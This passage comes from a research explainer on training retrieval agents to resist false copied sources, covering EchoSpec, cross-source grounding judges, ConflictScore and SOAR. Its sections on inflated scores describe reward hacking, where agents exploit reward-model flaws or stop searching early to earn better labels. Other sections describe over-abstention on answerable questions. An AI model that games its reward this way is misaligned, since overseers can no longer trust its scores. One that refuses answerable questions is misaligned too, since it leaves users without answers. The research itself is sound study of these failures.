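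An agent could still do well by taking a different shortcut and learning to prefer encyclopaedias, because the primary evidence is always a Wikipedia passage and the added pages are always short, unsupported claims. That preference wouldn't help if an encyclopaedia had copied the newspaper's 80%.

The fourth edit also trains the agent to accept whatever is in the primary document. Accepting it is right when a record has changed, but the agent gets no practice at questioning a record whose figures are impossible.

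### Demonstrations with a hidden hint

Untrained agents rarely search past the first copies, so reinforcement learning would have few good attempts to strengthen. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which they produce in four steps:

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tries each question several times in edited and unedited collections. Its prompt includes a note that lists the articles leading to the answer, such as Flannery's and then Hearst's.
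2. The researchers keep an attempt only if it finds the evidence and answers correctly, or abstains after at least three searches when the evidence is gone.
3. They discard attempts that search for a listed article before its title has come up in the question or the results. An agent without the note couldn't have known to look for it.
4. They discard attempts that mention the note, and remove the note from the rest.

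This left 3,582 demonstrations. Only 246 of them, about 7%, show an agent abstaining.

The 32-billion model is no better than the 7-billion model at resisting copies without the note, but its demonstrations were much more useful. Deference after the full training was 28.9% with the 32-billion model's demonstrations and 51.5% when the 7-billion model wrote its own with the same kind of note.

### What the reward pays for

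Reinforcement learning then adds a reward that depends on both the response and the evidence the agent found.

| State of the collection | Right answer, evidence found | Right answer, evidence not found | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Evidence deleted | none exists | none exists | 1 | −0.1 |

The agent also earns a bonus of 0.3 for finding the primary evidence and up to 0.15 for the articles that lead to it. An agent that reads Flannery's and Hearst's articles and still gets the year wrong earns 0.35 in total. One that copies a correct date from an unsupported page, without finding either article, earns 0.25. The bonus doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining, because the agent keeps it either way.

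A penalty of 0.1 is very small. Under the threshold rule for such penalties, an agent that has found the evidence should answer whenever it is more than about 9% (0.1/1.1) sure of being right. The researchers did not test penalties above 0.2.

If the agent hasn't found the evidence, a right answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. That calculation assumes that the evidence exists. An agent that has searched without success can't be sure of this, and abstaining earns a full point if the evidence is gone. Let q be the probability that the researchers deleted it, and c the probability that the agent's answer is right if they did not. Abstaining then has an expected reward of q, and answering has 0.35(1 − q)c − 0.1. Answering is better when

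c > (q + 0.1) ÷ [0.35(1 − q)].

The researchers deleted the evidence in about one in eight training attempts. With q at 12.5%, the agent should answer only if c is above about 73%, and if q is above about 19%, it should always abstain. Maximising the reward therefore requires much more caution than the 9% suggests. The trained agent didn't learn this caution well, since it still answered 62% of the questions with deleted evidence.

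### How dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty

Standard GRPO would weaken the effect of the penalty's size, because it subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a question, abstaining twice and answering wrongly four times. If abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 0.1, the mean is −0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.047. With a penalty of 3, they are −2 and 1.41. The penalty, mean and standard deviation are all 30 times as large, so the normalised scores stay the same.

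| Penalty | Standard GRPO: abstaining / wrong | Subtracting the mean only: abstaining / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.41 / −0.71 | +0.07 / −0.03 |
| 3 | +1.41 / −0.71 | +2.00 / −1.00 |

Under standard GRPO, a tiny penalty pushes the agent towards abstaining as strongly as a large one does. Che and colleagues found that the penalty's size also cancels out in groups where only one attempt answers. The size does matter in groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. But groups without a right answer are common on hard questions, and even the trained agent gets only 27% right in the unedited collection.

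In Yang and colleagues' experiments, standard GRPO with a penalty of 0.1 raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. They therefore subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean doesn't help when all six attempts repeat the false claim, because every score is −0.1 and every advantage is zero. The researchers also tried comparing such attempts partly with the agent's average score on the same question in the unedited collection. If that average is 0.5 and counts for 35% of the comparison, each attempt gets an advantage of −0.21 instead of zero. This change didn't reduce deference with eight copies, and abstention on deleted evidence fell from 38% to 32%, so they left it out of the standard version.

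### What improved and why

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. TrustRAG is a filter that groups similar search results and removes suspicious clusters before the model reads them.

| Version | Deference, one copy | Deference, eight copies | Found evidence, eight copies | Correct, eight copies | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
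| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| EchoSpec, no penalty for wrong answers | 12.9% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% | 20.6% |
| EchoSpec, with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

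Reinforcement learning did not help against copies until demonstrations had shown the model how to search past them. Removing the penalty hardly changed deference but greatly reduced abstention when the evidence had been deleted. Neither removing the bonus for finding evidence nor giving full marks for right answers without finding it changed the results with false copies by more than chance could explain. The extra reward for grounded answers may still matter when the copies are true, because without it the agent found the evidence for 26% of those questions instead of 31%.

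Better searching accounts for only part of the improvement. Judging from the researchers' figures, with eight copies, the trained model found the evidence for roughly 44% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 20% for the untrained model. If nothing else had changed, deference would have fallen only from about 62% to 52%. But when the trained model found the evidence, it gave the false answer in only 6% to 13% of cases, compared with 31% for the untrained model. This is a rough comparison because the two models got different questions right, but it suggests that EchoSpec taught the model to use evidence as well as to find it. The result for Search-R1 with three forced searches fits this explanation, since it found the evidence more often than EchoSpec did but still got only 11% of the questions right.

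With eight copies, the filter alone lowered deference more than the training did, but with one or three copies, it was much less effective than the training. The filter only removes pages, so it can't fetch the evidence they displaced. In the Flannery example, it removed the false copies and the model then abstained, although one more search would have found the Hearst article. The filter also removes true copies, and with eight of these in the collection, it cut the untrained model's accuracy from about 47% to 23%. The filter and the training work well together because they address different parts of the problem.

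EchoSpec had similar effects on two other small models, and the trained Qwen model deferred no more often with two search engines it had never used. Its training copies were written by Qwen3-32B. When shown eight test copies from the same model, it deferred 19.0% of the time, but with eight from Microsoft's Phi-4 it deferred 38.8% of the time. Untrained Qwen deferred about equally often on both sets, so the trained agent had probably learned something about the style of the copies.

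EchoSpec's Qwen model improved little at judging when evidence was missing. It abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of those with the evidence intact, a gap no wider than that of the best untrained model. The Llama version did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, though this result comes from a single run.

On seven ordinary question sets, Qwen with EchoSpec got 34.9% right and about 39% wrong, and declined the rest. Search-R1 got 38.4% right and nearly all the others wrong. For most users, the large drop in wrong answers outweighs the small drop in right ones, even if the agent often can't identify the reason it should decline.

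### Searching less without finding more

A reward can also discourage repetition directly. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to judge claims from linked evidence. The model earned points for giving the right verdict, counting its sources correctly and visiting different ones, and lost points for revisiting a source. Its accuracy rose by 41.5 percentage points and the share of repeated visits fell by 36.9.

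But when six sources were available, the trained model reached only about a third of them, compared with more than four fifths before training. Three of the five training set-ups had only two sources to find, so the model may have learned to stop after two. On real scientific claims, which were not part of the training, it repeated itself less, and its accuracy fell.

EchoSpec's bonus avoids this problem because an agent can't earn it by stopping early. But it requires the researchers to know in advance which document is the primary evidence, and for many questions on the open web nobody has identified one.

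### Copies with nothing behind them

EchoSpec never deletes the primary evidence and adds false copies at the same time, either in training or in the test collections. In the Merrowby example, the agent would therefore not be tested on the case where five web pages give 80% but no census survives.

The nearest figures come from questions where the evidence existed but the trained agent didn't find it among eight copies. With copies from Phi-4, it gave the false answer 57% of the time and abstained 15%. It would therefore probably repeat the 80% more often than not. Even if it abstained, it is trained to reply only with the word "ABSTAIN", so the user wouldn't learn that the pages had given a figure or that the figure came from a single unexplained source.

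## Rewarding independent sources and open handling of conflict

Yang and colleagues could reward an agent for finding the primary evidence only because they already knew which document it was. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by scoring how a response uses whatever documents the search returned. They audited 256 responses from a search assistant that had all passed a check of the final answer, and found that a third cited several sources that all derived from the same one. Training a small model on their score raised the share of responses with full marks from 4.9% to only 9.8%.

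### Four answers of 1945

In one of the paper's examples, four responses all give the answer 1945 but rely on evidence of different quality. An outcome reward would give each response 1 point. Zhao and colleagues instead have a judge model apply up to six checks to each response. The first check a response fails determines its label, and a response that passes every check gets a 7.

| Check | What the response must do | Label if it fails |
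|---|---|---|
| Citation | Cite an existing document on the right topic for its core claim | 1 |
| Number of sources | Rest the claim on at least two sources | 2 |
| Independence | Cite sources with at least two evidence roots | 3 |
| Conflict | Acknowledge any real conflict among the retrieved documents | 4 |
| Reporting | If the documents agree, keep their conditions and limits. If they conflict, state which source supports which position | 5 |
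| Weighing | If the documents conflict, prefer the better source and explain why, or explain why the evidence can't settle the matter | 6 |

An answer of "1945" would therefore score 1 if it cited nothing, 2 if it cited a single source, and 3 if it cited three reprints of one news report. It would score 7 if it cited two independent sources that agree and reported them accurately.

For the independence check, the judge groups the cited sources by evidence root. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release share a root, while separate interviews, measurements or datasets have different roots. To identify shared roots, the judge looks for clues such as near-identical wording or a credit to a news agency. Counting different websites would have been useless because almost every response would have passed.

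### One response through the checks

Suppose a search for the Merrowby figure returns three sources. The census table and the water company's register of connected homes both give 64%, while the medical officer's report gives 78%. The agent answers 64% and cites the census and the register. It adds that the medical officer gave 78%, and prefers the lower figure because the census counted every household and the medical officer's report doesn't explain its method.

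The citations exist and are on topic, and two sources support the 64%. The census and the register are separate records, so the response passes the independence check. It scores a 7 because it acknowledges the conflict, attributes each figure and gives a sound reason for its choice. It would have scored a 4 if it had left out the medical officer, or a 5 if it had said only that "some sources differ".

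A response that didn't settle on one figure could also get a 7, as long as it explained what was missing and didn't sound sure of either figure. But this applies only when documents conflict. If the documents lack the answer, a response that said only "the documents do not say" would probably get a 1, because the citation check requires at least one cited factual claim.

The order of the labels is also questionable. A response that cited only the census table would get a 2, while one that gave 80% and cited the five copied web pages would get a 3. A second source is valuable when the first gives no evidence for its claim, but much less so when the first is primary evidence.

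### What an answer check let through

The audited responses came from Tencent's Yuanbao, a Chinese search assistant.

| Result | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several sources with one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict not mentioned | 32 | 12.5% |
| Conflict mentioned, but positions not properly attributed | 16 | 6.3% |
| Agreeing sources misreported | 9 | 3.5% |
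| Sources badly weighed | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every check | 85 | 33.2% |

Zhao and colleagues call the most common failure *false corroboration*. An outcome reward would have reinforced those 85 responses as strongly as the 85 that passed every check.

The 12.5% figure understates how often the assistant missed conflicts. Only 144 responses reached the conflict check, and the documents conflicted in 54 of these. The assistant failed to mention the conflict in 32 of the 54 and passed every check in only five.

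The data come from one service and are mostly in Chinese, so the rates may differ elsewhere. False corroboration does harm when the shared source is wrong, but the audit can't show how often that happens because it sampled only responses whose answers had been judged correct.

Much copying is ordinary publishing practice. Metales and colleagues classified 150 pairs of news articles that their software had matched across outlets. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same news agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 22 involved licensed content, eight involved a press release and one involved an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

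### Building examples of rare failures

A judge trained on ordinary responses would see few well-handled or badly handled conflicts. One set of responses from Qwen3-8B provided 2,636 training examples for the citation check but only 72 for the reporting of conflicts. Zhao and colleagues therefore built examples in three steps:

1. They took a real question with its retrieved documents, identified the core claim and grouped the supporting documents by evidence root.
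2. If the example needed something the documents lacked, such as a contradiction, they inserted documents that supplied it.
3. They rewrote the final answer so that it failed at a chosen check or passed them all.

At first, a simple rule using date format, tidiness and length found 90.5% of the planted documents with no false alarms, so a judge could have learned to look for those documents instead of conflicts. The researchers then matched each planted document to the style of its neighbours, put it in a random position and added the same number of documents to every example. After these changes, the rule found none of them. About 81% of the answers that weighed sources badly also used emphatic wording, so the researchers rewrote these in a neutral tone.

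For the test set, other models had to reproduce every verdict, and human experts then decided which examples to keep. This left 1,160 of 1,856 examples. The filtering probably removed many borderline cases, so a judge's accuracy on this test may overstate its accuracy on ordinary responses.

### Training the judge, then the answering model

The researchers first fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on a larger model's reasoning about each check, keeping only the reasoning that led to the correct verdict. They then used GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts. The table shows how often each version chose the correct label from seven options.

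| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | GRPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.3% | 54.7% | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 56.5% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6% and has 80 times as many parameters as the smaller Qwen. Models trained on constructed examples scored higher than those trained on ordinary responses, by 12.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20.2 for the larger one. But the test examples were constructed in the same way as the training examples, which favours those models.

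The 4-billion-parameter judge then served as the reward model for an answering model, Qwen3-8B. Search was frozen, so the model received fixed documents and learned only to write the final answer. A separate, stronger judge labelled its responses to 512 questions before and after training.

| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2: one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3: one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
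| 4: conflict missed | 63 | 110 |
| 5: poor reporting | 53 | 123 |
| 6: poor weighing | 20 | 33 |
| 7: passed every check | 25 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, mostly because of better citation. If only the share of 1s had changed, and the other labels had kept their original proportions relative to each other, the mean would have risen to about 3.77, a rise equal to two-thirds of the actual gain. Some of the improvement in citation may be a change in format. In a related test, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included a plan to cite in 74 of 256 cases, but only eight of those 74 responses contained a citation.

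Zhao and colleagues point out that more responses also reached the later checks. Among responses with at least two sources, the share whose sources had a single root fell from 43% to 35%, so the model got somewhat better at citing independent sources. But among those that passed the independence check, the share with full marks was 15.5% before training and 15.8% after. This comparison is rough, because more questions reached that point after training, but it gives little sign that the model learned to handle conflict.

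The reward also didn't depend on whether the answer was correct, and the researchers don't report whether accuracy changed. They claim only better use of evidence, and recommend using the score alongside an answer check.

### Earning a better label without better evidence

Using a different judge for the final test offers some protection against a model that has learned to exploit flaws in its reward model. But the second judge applied the same six checks, so any weakness in the instructions for those checks could affect both judges.

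Zhao and colleagues announce another test for inflated scores, based on an "honest ceiling", but report no result from it. The idea is promising because a fixed set of documents limits how well an honest response can score. If every document that supports a claim copies one newspaper, no honest response can pass the independence check with that claim, so a label of 4 or more would show that the response had misled the judge. The judge lists the evidence roots it finds, so researchers could check that list against the documents.

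An agent that controls its own search and is trained on these labels might also learn to stop as soon as two independent sources agree, before it finds one that disagrees. Stopping early could raise its label, because responses in the audit that reached the conflict check passed everything in 80 of 90 cases when the documents agreed, compared with five of 54 when they conflicted. Frozen search prevents this behaviour, so nobody knows whether it would happen.

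Publishers can also disguise copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* warns that a reward for agreement that doesn't identify why reports agree can favour reports that derive from one another. Metales and colleagues tried to catch reworded copies by checking how many of the people, places and organisations in a report were missing from an earlier one. This check separated rewrites by language models from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of real articles derived from the same source.

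Using the two detectors together still helped. When the model phi4 judged claims from only one report per detected group, the share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites, but only to 34% for rewrites that contained invented details. Outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other would escape both detectors.

### Different conflicts need different responses

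The six checks treat most conflicts alike. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response depends on why sources differ. Human annotators read search results for 458 questions and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | Example | Right response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When the Titanic set sail: "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer directly, without hedging | 161 |
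| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Set out the positions neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | A wrong release date for a television series | Ignore the false source | 5 |

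The models tested are now old. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 36% of the questions with conflicting opinions or research, and to 74–83% of the others. On the conflicting questions, it tended to give only one side or heavily favour one. When the prompt named the correct category, the rates rose to 88% for the conflicting questions and 80–95% for the others. The model could therefore write suitable responses, but often didn't recognise which kind a question needed. Even with the categories explained, it identified the right one only 65% of the time.

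The two schemes sometimes call for different responses. When the question is how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, Cattan and colleagues accept a response that gives only the latest figure. Under Zhao's checks, the same response could get a 4 for ignoring documents with other figures. A reward that always requires a mention of conflict could teach a model to present old or false figures as if they might still be correct.

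Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation and suggest that search engines keep most of it out of the top results. But their misinformation category applies only when sources disagree. If all ten results repeated the same false claim, annotators would probably have chosen "no conflict", which calls for a direct answer without hedging.

### Counting documents for and against a claim

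Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure conflict with numbers. A model splits a response into separate claims, then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The *count* is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The *ratio* is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

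Lower scores are better on both measures. In the paper's worked example, four of six claims have documents on both sides, so the count is 0.67, and the ratio is 0.38. A qualified claim can score well because a document counts as support even if it backs only part of the claim. For example, a statement that most people should be vaccinated, with exceptions for certain allergies, can draw support from documents that seem to disagree.

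The ratio gives every document equal weight, so copies distort it. Suppose a search returns the census (64%), the medical officer's report (78%) and the five web pages (80%). Five documents support the 80% figure and two contradict it, which gives 2/7, or 0.29. One document supports the 64% figure and six contradict it, which gives 6/7, or 0.86. The copied figure therefore looks far less contested than the census figure. If the five pages counted as one source, both figures would score 0.67.

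Instructions to be balanced had little effect on the score. Liu and colleagues asked three models for short reports on 100 topics with conflicting documents. GPT-5.4-Mini's score fell from 0.513 to 0.504 when it was told to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and to 0.502 with more detailed rules. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.539 to 0.558 with the detailed rules.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the measure itself may be partly responsible. The detailed rules required attribution, but when a model splits up an attributed sentence such as "the census gives 64%, but the medical officer gives 78%", the result may be two contested claims. If used as a training reward, ConflictScore could then discourage the attribution that Zhao's checks require.

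Conflict detection was more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the right answer 84.9% of the time when given search results, and 89.0% after it was shown which claims had conflicting evidence. A prompt that only encouraged it to pay attention to evidence reached 86.8%. Among questions with a detected conflict, the feedback corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made five of 171 right answers wrong. The other three models gained less.

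In one of the spoiled answers, a model had correctly said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. It changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too. Pointing out a conflict doesn't help a model judge which side has better evidence.

### Separating memory from search results

A model may also present something it remembers, or has made up, as if it came from a document. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train search agents to keep memory and documents apart. Whenever the agent issues a query, the system also gives that query to the same model without the earlier reasoning, and records what it remembers. The agent sees the memory and the search results as separate passages and must declare which one its answer relies on. It earns a reward for a correct answer and a further reward if the answer matches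 the declared source.

A judge model then checked whether each agent's reasoning relied on the information provided. The table shows how often the reasoning of agents with 3 billion parameters did not.

| Agent | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, rewarded for correct answers | 16.08% | 7.57% |
| Separate passages, no reward for matching | 6.75% | 2.75% |
| Full SOAR | 4.05% | 1.34% |

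Most of the improvement came from separating the passages. SOAR also had higher average accuracy than Search-R1 on seven question sets (41.4% compared with 37.2%).

Under SOAR, an agent that remembers the 64% for Merrowby can name its memory as the source and still earn both rewards. But an agent that repeats the 80% from the five web pages and says it used the search results also earns the reward for matching. SOAR teaches a model to disclose whether a claim came from memory or search, but it doesn't teach the model to judge whether the source is reliable.

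### Who decides which source has authority

Zhao's weighing check ranks sources by authority: official regulatory documents first, then independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. The judge also considers how recent a source is and whether it directly confirms the claim. The researchers accept that their authority labels are practical choices and don't apply universally.

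The ranking works well for questions such as whether a regulator has approved a drug, because the regulator's own letter is the primary evidence. It works less well for how many people have died in a country's prisons, because the government has a motive to report a low number. Schuster and colleagues found that models already tend to favour government sources, and this reward could strengthen that preference even where it is misplaced.

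Popularity is another possible basis. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) rates 10,000 websites by PageRank, which gives a site a higher score when other high-scoring sites link to it. It rates basketball players, films and songs by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article on them. Choosing documents by authority improved answers to 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine. Prominence can therefore be a useful clue, but it is a poor guide to who holds the evidence. An archive that holds the Merrowby census might have far fewer sites linking to it than the tourist board does.

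Models' ratings usually matched PageRank less well when the models could read text from the page as well as its address. Yao and colleagues conclude that authority is different from writing style. However, PageRank doesn't take a page's text into account, so a model that lowered its rating because the page gave no evidence would also have matched PageRank less well.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) rates the authority of each type of source by subject. A personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. For each subject, a panel of ten specialists also rated the types of source, and their ratings agreed closely with the researchers' own. By this standard, 27.1% of about 761,000 citations by ten models were to unsuitable types of source.

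Models that chose suitable sources didn't always represent them accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented what the source said. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. The model's provider explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues suspect that differences between the companies' search systems are the cause, although models from one company also share training methods. If they are right, the search system largely determines how authoritative the sources are before the model reads anything.

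Researchers can also rely on an outside rater. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) takes its scores for credibility and political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a private organisation. Readers of such an audit can look up the ratings and dispute them, but if a developer used them as a training reward, they would influence the model's answers without users knowing.

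A reward can depend less on reputation if it favours reasons that a reader can check. Metales and colleagues use the independence of reports as their signal rather than the standing of the outlets. In the Merrowby conflict, a reader can judge the argument that the census counted every household without agreeing that census offices should always be trusted over medical officers.
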